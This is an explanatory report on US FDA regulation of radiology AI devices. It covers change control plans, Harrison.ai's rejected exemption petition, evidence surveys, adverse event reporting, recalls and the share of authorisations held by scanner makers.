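With a PCCP, the FDA reviews future changes before the company makes them. The company describes the changes and their tests in its application for the product. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. The guidance now in force, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), allows plans for AI devices in 510(k), De Novo and PMA applications. It recommends three parts:

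1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the company plans.
2. The modification protocol explains how the company will develop, test and release them.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will control the risks.

The protocol is the longest part of the plan. Its four components in the previous edition of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), are data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The company also has to link each planned change to the methods that apply to it, so that a reviewer can see which tests a retrained network must pass.

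A PCCP is not blanket permission for software that learns by itself, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The company must still follow its quality system and keep its labelling up to date, and the August 2025 guidance covers both (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If a change is not in the plan, the company must decide under the ordinary rules whether it needs a new 510(k).

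Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, received its PCCP with its De Novo grant. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the company describes an update it made under that plan. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and no patient could appear in both the training and test data. The company also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups.

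### Adding another maker's scanners

In the earlier example, the start-up's network reduced the contrast of small lesions by 9% on images from maker C's scanners, above the limit of 5%. Suppose the start-up leaves maker C's scanners out of its first product but includes a plan in its 510(k) to add them later. The numbers are again invented.

| Part of the plan | What the start-up writes |
|---|---|
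| Planned change | Retrain the same network design with scans from maker C, then add C's tested models to the list of supported scanners |
| Data | Training scans from four hospitals and test scans from three others, with no patient in both sets |
| Test on C's images | Noise falls by at least 20%, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss of lesion contrast lies below 5% |
| Test on A's and B's images | Neither result is more than one percentage point worse than with the current version |
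| Release | One new version for all hospitals, with revised instructions and a notice to every customer |
| Impact assessment | Benefit: more hospitals can use the software. Main risk: the retrained network erases lesions. Controls: the tests above, and the original image stays available |

The start-up's indications mention only "the listed MRI scanners", so adding maker C lengthens the list without changing what the software is for. But the network uses the same parameters for every scanner, so training it on C's images can also change how it handles A's and B's. The company might easily forget to test it on those images too.

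If the true loss of contrast on C's images is 3%, and it varies between patients with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the number of patients the start-up needs for an 80% chance of passing is roughly:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 6 ÷ (5 − 3)]² ≈ 71

All 71 must have small lesions and a scan from one of C's machines. The plan therefore saves the start-up a fee and a wait, but the start-up must still do the study.

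The plan should also limit how many networks the start-up may test. A network with a true loss of exactly 5% has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the start-up tests ten such networks, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

If the loss is still 7% after retraining, the start-up cannot release the new version under the plan or raise the limit to 8% on its own. It also cannot use the plan to add children's scans or a new body part.

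### Caption Health and regulation 892.2055

Caption Health's software uses ultrasound videos of the heart to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. The FDA cleared the software in January 2022, after 313 days, according to *K210747 Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*. In September 2022, Caption resubmitted it with a PCCP as a De Novo request, and the FDA granted the request on 24 February 2023. The PCCP was the only new element, and Caption supplied no new performance tests.

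The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* lists four changes that Caption may make:

- retraining on additional data;
- using additional ultrasound views of the heart;
- improving how the software implements its main algorithms;
- making the algorithms faster.

Each test set must contain a minimum share of new data, and Caption may use a set only a limited number of times for the same purpose. The public summary does not give either number. Caption locks the algorithm before each release and intends to have one version for the whole country. It asks every customer to install each update and follows up until they do.

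The published targets leave room for the software to get worse. In Caption's test on 186 patients from three US hospitals, the typical difference between the software's ejection fraction and the experts', calculated in the same way as RMSE, was 7.21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.62 to 7.74). The plan requires a difference below 9.2 points. With a similar number of patients, an updated version with an error of 8.5 points, almost a fifth larger, could probably pass. The published list of criteria is incomplete, so the plan may also require a comparison with the previous version, as Fibresolve's did.

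Caption's grant created the device type in regulation 892.2055, AI measurement software with a PCCP. The eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* sets out the special controls. A company must:

1. describe its algorithms and training data, verify the software, analyse its hazards, and test performance on independent data with enough cases from important groups;
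2. document the planned changes and the methods for developing and testing them;
3. assess the risks of those changes and find ways to reduce them;
4. describe in the labelling the patients, users, compatible equipment, test results and situations in which the software may fail, disclose the PCCP, and include a version history, a description of the changes made and an explanation of how users will learn of new ones.

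Later products of this type still need a 510(k), according to the June 2026 order in the Federal Register. Innolitics' *QVD · Radiological Machine Learning Based Quantitative Imaging Software With Change Control Plan*, a copy of the FDA's records from that month, lists only Caption's software. The FDA allows adaptive algorithms under QVD but not under QIH. Caption's software is locked, however, so the listing includes no example of an adaptive one.

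No other company has used this class, possibly because companies don't need it. More than 30 other radiology AI devices have PCCPs outside it. The first company to get FDA authorization for a plan had to create a new device type, while later ones could include their plans in ordinary submissions.

### How many products have a plan

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices of all kinds that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

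The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 devices with a PCCP among 1,080 radiology submissions up to April 2026, or about 3%. The number is growing. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025, roughly 9% of that year's radiology AI clearances based on AuntMinnie's minimum count of 255.

FDA staff gave higher figures at a radiology conference in December 2025. Allyn reported that the agency had received more than 350 PCCP submissions and authorised more than 110 devices with plans. These totals probably include devices without AI.

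Public documents often leave out details of a plan. In *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the FDA recommends that the summary of its decision cover the planned changes, the tests, the required performance and how users will hear about updates. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements and found public information on all of them for 72% of the plans. In the radiology preprint, the devices' public documents scored an average of 5 on a scale of 0 to 8. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring or a fall in performance that would trigger retraining. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the device's own summary did not match, so a hospital should ask the company directly whether its product has a plan.

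Dabek and colleagues call the low use of PCCPs a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to using them have not been identified. One barrier may be that a company has to know early which changes it will want. A company that decides it wants a plan only after clearance needs another submission to add one, as Caption did.

### Harrison.ai's petition

A PCCP helps a company update an existing product, but Harrison.ai wanted to add new products. Its chest X-ray software can look for more than 100 findings at once, while its nine FDA clearances cover only 13 uses across chest X-rays and brain CT.

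The petition blamed US regulation for what it called an "innovation gap" with Europe. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, it argued that companies often cut their products down for the US market and seek clearance only for narrow diagnostic tasks. Harrison.ai, which would have benefited directly from the exemption, adds in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and that the country could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

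Under the proposal, a company with a CADt clearance could sell further CADt products without a 510(k). A clearance for CADe, CADx or CADe/x would cover future products of any of those three types. All existing special controls and quality rules would still apply, and companies could still choose to file a 510(k). The American College of Radiology (2026) lists the additional conditions:

- a plan for monitoring performance after sale;
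- AI results that a hospital can export;
- instructions that users can open within the software;
- sales only to sites with a training programme for the device, where qualified users can interpret the images without its help.

The first Trump administration proposed something similar in its last days, in January 2021, when it sought to end 510(k) review for many kinds of devices, including CAD software. The Biden administration halted the plan after radiology groups objected, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

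The law allows the FDA to exempt a class II device type if a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. The notice from the FDA (2025) about the petition gives four factors that it generally considers:

1. The device type has no significant history of false claims or of risks that come from its inherent characteristics.
2. The characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established.
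3. Users can readily detect changes that affect safety or effectiveness before they cause harm, or such changes would not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
4. Changes are unlikely to put the device in a different class.

If the FDA does not answer such a petition within 180 days, the petition counts as granted. The agency refused this one less than three weeks before that deadline.

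### What radiologists and patient advocates said

Harrison.ai counted 48 public comments, and most opposed the proposal. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) asked the FDA to reject it. *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), from the National Center for Health Research, a think tank, also opposed a broad exemption. The American College of Radiology took no clear side but made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted a modified form of the petition.

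The main dispute was whether clearing one product provides much evidence about the next. The RSNA pointed out that good results on mammograms do not carry over to lung nodules or brain tumours, where the patients, images and sources of error are different. Members of the American College of Radiology had similar doubts, and the College warned that a company could seek clearance for a simple product to avoid review of more difficult ones.

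It suggested requiring an earlier clearance for the same device type, a related kind of scan and AI with similar risks. Under that rule, a clearance for detection on chest X-rays would not cover detection on chest CT, but experience with chest CT could count towards a product for abdominal CT. A clearance for a conventional neural network would generally not cover a product built on a foundation model.

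Critics also worried about errors that nobody notices. Unlike a faulty pump, which may stop or sound an alarm, faulty imaging software may leave a lesion unmarked. The RSNA called such failures "silent", and the National Center for Health Research argued that routine testing might not reveal a problem until it had harmed many patients. The Center cited older CADe software for mammograms, which hospitals adopted widely before a large study found that it had not improved cancer detection.

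The College's members feared that hospitals would have to do more of the checking. Radiology practices receive no separate payment for testing or monitoring AI, and small ones may not have the staff to do it. Hospitals would also lose the public 510(k) summaries, now their main source of information about a product before they buy it. The College wanted a public model card for each exempt device and a national registry to compare how devices perform in different hospitals.

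The College came close to Harrison.ai's view on one point, suggesting that the FDA could consider replacing the reader study with a standalone test if only doctors who can interpret the images unaided may use the device. The RSNA wanted the FDA to make PCCPs mandatory, let users as well as companies report problems under them, and give hospitals long-term access to earlier software versions.

### The FDA's reasons for refusing

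The FDA replied on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page letter, which AuntMinnie quotes at length. The agency argued that a 510(k) decision compares one device with one predicate and does not show that the company is good at developing such software or will use the same methods next time. A new use may require different clinical expertise, different scans and another way of establishing the reference standard.

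In support, the FDA described its experience with one CAD product code, which is not named in the published quotations. Over several years, the agency had put on hold every 510(k) it eventually cleared under this code, in each case at least partly because of deficiencies in the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the companies already had another CAD product on the market.

The agency also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists can readily detect harmful software changes by looking at the images. When software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, a doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether the mark is correct. Doctors may discover an error only after it has contributed to a wrong diagnosis, or they may never discover it.

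Finally, the petition would have let each company judge its product's risks and design its own monitoring plan, with no procedure for the FDA to evaluate that plan. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency also mentioned variable performance and the limits of monitoring after sale. Al-Faruque's *This Week at FDA* (2026) reports that the agency considered the exemption contrary to the public interest and legally impossible. The agency suggested PCCPs and early discussions through Q-Submissions instead.

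### How well the refusal answers the petition

The FDA's strongest argument concerns hidden errors, because it relates directly to one of the factors for an exemption. Training does not solve the problem, since even an excellent radiologist cannot see a biopsy result in a mammogram. The argument is somewhat weaker for triage software, because a radiologist still reads every scan in the usual way, so a petition limited to triage would have been harder to refuse.

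The FDA also had good reason to doubt that one clearance predicts the quality of the next product. The holds support this doubt, but less strongly than they first appear to, because about 80% of all radiology submissions from fiscal 2025 had a hold. If each submission under the CAD code had the same independent 80% chance of a hold, the chance that all of them had one would be about 11% for ten submissions and about 1 in 7,500 for 40. The published quotations do not include the number of submissions under that code.

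Harrison.ai takes the same statistic as a sign that the FDA should re-examine the evidence it demands. It states the statistic more loosely, saying that performance testing was the reason in most cases, while AuntMinnie reports that it was among the reasons in every case. Under either version, the number of holds can't settle the dispute because it doesn't show what companies did during them. The reviews kept worse products off the market if companies retrained their networks or withdrew weak claims, but mainly caused delay if companies only rearranged results they already had. The FDA could find out from its files and publish the answer, along with the most common deficiencies so that other companies can avoid them.

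A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can cover retraining or support for more scanners. But a company that wants its software to detect a new disease is usually making a new claim, which needs its own evidence and review. Harrison.ai is therefore right that PCCPs, the FDA's suggested alternative, leave most of the problem of adding new products unsolved.

The petition would not have removed the largest expense either, because it kept the special controls. Makers of CADe, CADx and CADe/x software would still have needed evidence that readers perform better with it. They would have avoided the fee and the months of review, but no FDA reviewer would have checked the study before the product went on sale.

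That study could become very large for a product with 100 findings. If a company wanted 30 positive cases for each finding and no patient had more than one finding, it would need 3,000 positive cases. At the four minutes per reading assumed in the earlier budget, each radiologist would spend 400 hours reading these cases once with the software and once without it. Twenty radiologists at $300 an hour would cost $2.4 million. Many patients have several findings, so the company would need fewer cases, but the study would still be far larger than one for a product that marks a single disease.

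Since the refusal, Harrison.ai has supported a proposal from the public comments to use standalone tests as the main evidence instead. This would cut much of the cost but would not show how much the software helps doctors. The FDA could require a reader study for the most dangerous and most difficult findings and accept standalone tests for the rest, though it has not proposed this.

Nobody outside the FDA can tell how often its demands lead companies to remove useful findings from their products. According to Harrison.ai, the agency records withdrawals and refusals but does not systematically track products whose scope narrows during review. Comparing the findings in each original submission with those in the cleared version would give a first estimate, though it would miss findings that companies dropped before applying.

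## How well tested are cleared devices, and what happens after they are sold?

Public FDA records describe few tests of imaging AI on new patients and almost none that measured whether patients did better. Once a product is on sale, the FDA relies mainly on reports of harm and malfunctions, which seldom include missed lesions.

### What the surveys counted

Outsiders usually have to rely on the summaries that the FDA publishes after its decisions to learn how companies tested their devices. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, read the documents for 717 radiology devices authorised by June 2024. Only 33 had prospective testing, in which a company collects new cases for the test instead of using old ones. Only 56 had a "human in the loop", meaning a person used the device during the test. More devices, 208,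 had clinical testing, a broader category that need not be prospective. Six devices had all three types of testing.

Three other surveys covered AI devices of all kinds, about three-quarters of them in radiology. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) looked for any study of diagnostic or predictive performance, including tests on old scans. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) recorded whether each device's FDA summary gave a study design. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest definition. It counted trials in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov that the FDA summaries link to, then checked whether each trial's main result concerned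 patients' health.

| Survey | Devices | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717, radiology only | Prospective testing | 33 (5%) |
| | | Human in the loop | 56 (8%) |
| | | Clinical testing | 208 (29%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | Clinical performance study of any design | 505 (56%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Any stated study design | 368 (53%) |
| | | Randomised trial | 6 (1%) |
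| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Registered trial linked from the summary | 34 (2.5%) |
| | | Such a trial with a patient outcome as its main measure | 3 (0.2%) |

The results range from 0.2% to 56% largely because the definitions differ. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted patient outcomes such as survival, serious illness and the ability to manage daily life, but not measures of accuracy such as sensitivity or AUC. Their title is also stronger than their method supports, because a summary dates from the FDA's decision and cannot link to a trial that began later. They acknowledge that they may also have missed unregistered and unpublished studies. Even so, they found registered trials for only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices, compared with 12 of 126 in cardiology.

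Testing may be improving. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, Lee, Jay and colleagues (2026) examined 70 devices, most of which analyse images to plan operations or find fractures. The average share of devices with no clinical testing fell from 62% in 2017–2019 to 18% in 2022–2024. Only six devices had a prospective trial, but four of them reached the market in 2024.

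### Missing from the summary, or never done?

A test missing from a summary may still be in the company's file. Of the 505 studies Windecker and colleagues found, 259 had no stated design, and another 180 summaries did not make clear whether there had been a clinical study. The surveys therefore underestimate how much testing companies do, but they accurately show how little a hospital can check before buying.

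In 218 cases, however, the summary explicitly stated that the company had done no clinical performance study. This is easier to defend for a program that only measures the volume of an organ, because a comparison with experts' outlines tests its claim quite directly. The most common product codes in Sivakumar and colleagues' survey, LLZ and QIH, cover image processing and measurement.

Old scans can also be good enough to measure an algorithm's accuracy, because a scan is the same whenever the software analyses it. But a retrospective test can't show whether alerts reach the radiologist in time, how doctors respond to them, or whether the software still works after the hospital updates its scanner.

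The tests also tend to be small. Lin and colleagues found a median sample size of 300 in the summaries that gave one. If half of those patients have the disease and the software detects 90% of them, the margin of error for sensitivity is about five percentage points. A sample of this size is adequate for an overall figure but leaves few patients in each subgroup. In Windecker and colleagues' survey, only 29% of the clinical studies came with information by sex, and 23% by age.

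Abulibdeh and colleagues want companies to run trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance and to measure outcomes such as deaths. For most imaging software, that would be either too much or too little. Suppose a triage program lowered the death rate among patients with a certain condition from 10% to 9%, a large effect for software that only reorders a list. A trial would need about 27,000 of these patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 2,000, it could reliably detect only a fall in the death rate of about a third. It would be more realistic to require prospective studies of intermediate results, such as time to treatment or the number of cancers found.

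### Chains of predicates

The main objection to the 510(k) is that a product can be cleared by comparison with an earlier one that was itself backed by thin evidence. If company A's product reached the market this way, company B may not have to show much more when it uses A's product as a predicate, and nor may company C when it uses B's. Lin and colleagues warn that small risks could accumulate over several generations of products.

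Suppose, for example, that the first product finds 90% of lesions and the FDA accepts each successor whose detection rate is at most two percentage points below its predicate's. The fifth successor could then find only 80%, even though every comparison looked acceptable.

In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared in 2024 and found that the typical predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, five generations of devices, each the predicate for the next, take about 11 years. Of the 141 predicates, 137 had themselves come through the 510(k) pathway, and 50 were not on the FDA's list of AI devices.

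The objection is less convincing for software that detects or diagnoses disease, because the special controls apply to every new product, whatever its predicate. According to *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, some product codes also have minimum scores. Triage software under QFM, for example, needs an AUC above 0.95. A fixed minimum would prevent the slow decline in the invented example.

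Image processing has no such controls, so the chain matters more there. Standards can still rise, as when Subtle Medical set a stricter noise target for SubtleHD than for SubtleMR. But neither product's public record includes a test of whether radiologists still found small lesions, which is more important than meeting a noise target.

Windecker and colleagues point out that FDA rules also allow a company to use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate. This is reasonable if the recall fixed a minor fault, but less so if the fault showed that the original tests were inadequate.

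### Duties after clearance

A company must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report any malfunction that would likely cause death or serious injury if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

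If a company corrects or removes a product to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to tell the FDA within ten working days. Such an action can count as a recall even if hospitals keep the product and only install an update. The FDA assigns each recall a class, from I (a reasonable chance of serious harm or death) to III (little chance of any harm). This is the reverse of device classes, where III is the highest risk.

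The FDA publishes adverse event reports in its MAUDE database. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. Two products unrelated to imaging, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. They also report that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, but this conflicts with the paper's own table, where the four largest product codes make up 82%.

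That table contains few reports on imaging software: 11 for LLZ, two for the triage code QAS, and none for QIH or the codes for CADe, CADx and CADe/x. The main exception is HeartFlow's analysis of blood flow in the heart's arteries, with 101 reports. In one 2019 case, a patient received a negative result, later developed serious chest pain and turned out to have needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to one of its human analysts.

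### Why a missed lesion rarely becomes a report

A missed finding can be reported only if someone discovers it. If the software and the radiologist both overlook a small tumour, another hospital may find it a year later without knowing that software analysed the first scan. Even when doctors discover an error, they may not connect it with a device or know how to report it, and many hospitals have a culture of not reporting, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*. Because the radiologist signed the report, the miss may look like a human mistake.

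It is also unclear whether a miss counts as a malfunction. Software with a sensitivity of 90% should miss one in ten patients who have the disease, so a single miss fits what the company promised. Babic and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. Software that gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease may still be accurate across patients, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy.

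A fault may therefore be visible only in a large group of patients. Suppose a scanner update lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. At a hospital that scans 100 patients with the disease each year, the software would miss about 20 of them instead of 10. No single miss would look unusual, so only someone who counted them all would notice the change.

MAUDE can't make up for this. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date. The database also doesn't record how often hospitals use each product, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. The small number of reports about imaging software is therefore only weak evidence that the software is safe.

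### Recalls

Three research groups have studied recalls of AI devices. Lin and colleagues did so as part of their survey; Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*; and Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. All three used versions of the same FDA list, so their results overlap.

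| | Lin and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices examined | 691 | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 40 (5.8%) | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Number of recalls | 113 | 182 | Not given |
| Timing | Not given | 43% of recalls within a year of clearance | Half of the recalled devices within 458 days |
| Most common problem | Software (85 recalls) | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109 recalls) | Use of the device (12 recalled devices) |

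Lee and colleagues report that the share of recalls in the first year was about twice that for all 510(k) devices, and argue that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures of AI. But many recalls had little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list flipped images, lost scans and a program that could bring up the wrong patient when a doctor compared scans. Two recalls concerned lubricating grease that could cause false marks on head scans.

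Hardware may also explain some of the link between recalls and poor testing. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. They also recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Scanners have more parts that can fail, and they often reach the market without a clinical study.

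The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other differences. For a typical radiology system with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, with odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, but they did not adjust for hardware.

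The same problem affects the finding that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that the large scanner makers, which sell the machines most prone to recalls, are publicly traded.

### Monitoring in use

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment*, which closed on 1 December 2025, acknowledges that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked which measures and data hospitals and companies use to track performance, and what prompts them to investigate a decline. It did not propose any new requirements.

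The FDA has since started to pay for research. On 3 December 2026, the patient safety organisation ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method in November and gave no timetable or contract value. In August, ECRI had already extended its voluntary problem-reporting network to AI errors, and it has begun to receive reports. The network gives hospitals another place to report errors, but it still relies on staff to notice them.

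The FDA awarded a second contract, worth $1.29 million, to Cognita Imaging in September 2026. The company will use several large language models as a "jury" to evaluate AI-written radiology reports from a million examinations, according to *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026). If the models' evaluations match those of radiologists, hospitals could check every report instead of a small sample.

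A hospital could more simply track how often its software raises an alert, which requires no extra work from doctors but can miss a serious decline in performance. In the earlier example, software with 90% sensitivity and specificity flagged 116 of 1,000 scans. If its sensitivity fell to 80%, it would still flag 114.

A better check would compare the alerts with the radiologists' final reports to find lesions that the radiologist found and the software missed. To find lesions that both missed, the hospital would also need later scans, biopsies or diagnoses, some from other hospitals.

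Schabacker also doubts that a human check offers much protection if it is mainly a formality. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted and still not know how often the doctor catches an important error. The FDA justifies putting triage software in class II by assuming that a radiologist still reads every scan properly, so hospitals would need to test that assumption too.

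### Can the burden be heavy and the evidence thin?

Both complaints can be true, because much of what companies pay for does not count as evidence in the surveys. For example, Therapixel's two reader studies for MammoScreen 2.0 must have been expensive, but they would not be counted as trials with patient outcomes. In the illustrative budget for a first CADe product, less than a third went directly to readers, test scans and the reference standard. The rest paid for staff and consultants, who also have to handle documentation, security and the quality system.

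Complaints that testing is too burdensome and complaints that it is too limited can both be valid, because they tend to concern different products. Reader studies are a burden mainly for companies whose software detects or diagnoses disease. The evidence is thinnest for reconstruction and enhancement software, such as noise filters, which rarely has to pass a detection test.

Companies do most of their testing before sale, when nobody can yet know how the software will perform in hundreds of hospitals. After clearance, most companies are not required to have a monitoring plan. More testing before sale would raise costs without showing how the software performs after the next scanner update.

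Requiring a prospective trial for every product would strengthen the evidence but greatly increase the burden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that poorly calibrated rules for generative AI could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, and a universal trial requirement carries the same risk. A more selective approach would require detection tests for ambitious enhancement claims and monitoring for products whose errors are hard to see. The FDA could offset some of the added burden by no longer requiring documents that rarely affect its decisions, though it would first have to identify them.

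Fuller public summaries would cost very little by comparison, because companies already have the study design, the number of cases and sites, and the results by subgroup. If the FDA required them to publish this information, hospitals could tell well-tested products from poorly tested ones, and researchers would no longer have to guess whether an unreported test was done.

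## Do the requirements favour established scanner makers?

The same FDA requirements apply to scanner makers and entrants, but they are easier to meet for a company that already has cleared products, a working quality system and steady sales. The large scanner makers have all of these, and so do a few successful entrants. Scanner makers also control the raw data and have machines in thousands of hospitals, but those advantages come from the market, not from FDA rules.

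### Who holds the authorisations

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) sorts the 1,614 entries on the FDA's AI list up to June 2026 by manufacturer. Seven large scanner makers (GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers, Philips, Canon, United Imaging, Samsung and Fujifilm) hold 379 of them, or 23.5%. The other 1,235 entries belong to 552 manufacturers, most of which have only one entry.

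The scanner makers' share more than tripled around 2020 and has since fallen somewhat.

| Period | Seven scanner makers | Everyone else | Scanner makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 18 | 172 | 9.5% |
| 2020–2022 | 123 | 282 | 30.4% |
| 2023–June 2026 | 236 | 741 | 24.2% |

Between the last two periods, scanner makers' authorisations rose from about 41 a year to 67, while those of all other companies rose from 94 to 212. Many of these other companies are new. In 2025 alone, 87 manufacturers received their first authorisation on the list.

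Counts for individual companies depend on whether they include the products of companies they have bought. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*, which repeats a ranking by the newsletter The Imaging Wire, includes them. The table compares that ranking with Alshahrani's count and an earlier one from Radiology Business' *GE HealthCare leads with 72 AI-enabled devices*.

| Company | May 2024 (Radiology Business) | To March 2026 (RT Medical) | To June 2026 (Alshahrani) |
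|---|---|---|---|
| GE HealthCare | 72 | 130 | 109 |
| Siemens Healthineers | 64 | 95 | 96 |
| Philips | 27 | 58 | 49 |
| Canon | 28 | 48 | 46 |
| United Imaging | Not given | 40 | 45 |
| Aidoc | 23 | 33 | 35 |

RT Medical counts 21 more GE authorisations than Alshahrani does, although RT Medical's figures end three months earlier. Acquisitions probably explain most of the gap, since Alshahrani grouped companies mainly by name and acknowledges that this may have missed some acquisitions. Some of GE's apparent lead therefore consists of clearances obtained by entrants that GE later bought. In July 2025 GE HealthCare announced that it had reached 100 authorisations and was aiming for over 200 by 2028.

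The combined share of the six leading companies in the table has hardly changed in recent years. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that they held 24.5% of the list in 2024. They now hold 23.5%, by Alshahrani's count.

### AI in scanners and everything else

If owning the scanner is the main advantage, scanner makers should dominate AI that runs inside scanners and do less well elsewhere. Alshahrani's data allow a rough test of this, because the FDA gives scanners their own product codes.

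| Type of product | Seven scanner makers | Everyone else | Scanner makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners with AI | 288 | 111 | 72.2% |
| All other AI devices | 91 | 1,124 | 7.5% |

The two rows only roughly separate reconstruction from analysis. The first includes AI that positions the patient or chooses the scan settings, and the second includes entrants' enhancement software and devices outside radiology. Excluding the devices outside radiology would raise the 7.5% to at most about 11%, so the contrast would remain.

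It also explains why the scanner makers' share jumped around 2020. Scanners rose from 14% of all entries in 2016–2019 to 30% in 2020–2022, closely matching the rise in the scanner makers' share. These companies were adding AI to their machines rather than taking over the market for analysis.

GE and Siemens have more experience with FDA submissions for AI than any other company, but they don't hold a large part of the analysis market. This fits an advantage in hardware better than an advantage in dealing with the FDA, which should help them with analysis software too. However, they may have chosen to concentrate on software that helps to sell scanners.

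Lee and Youn sorted manufacturers by age and size. Of the 1,094 radiology authorisations up to the end of 2025, start-ups had 666 (61%) and large, long-established companies had 358 (33%). These labels are approximate because the researchers individually checked only the companies with the most devices and classified the rest by founding year and name. Not all of the 70 large companies make scanners.

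### What an earlier clearance is worth

A company can use another company's device as its predicate. Viz.ai, an entrant, opened the triage class in 2018, and 27 manufacturer groups have since obtained 85 further clearances under the same product code, QAS. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants on the list had led to a total of 181 later 510(k)s.

Owning the predicate still helps, and this advantage does come from FDA rules. A company can use a Special 510(k), a shorter type of submission, for certain changes to its own cleared device. In the second quarter of 2026, the median time to clearance for AI devices was 29 days for Specials and 170.5 days for ordinary 510(k)s, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. The five-person start-up in the earlier example, which spends $2,740 a day, would spend about $388,000 in the extra time. Much of the gap exists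 because Specials cover simpler changes, but a newcomer cannot use one for its first product, however simple.

The owner also has the predicate's full test results and the algorithm itself. For a CADe product, this may spare it a reader study.

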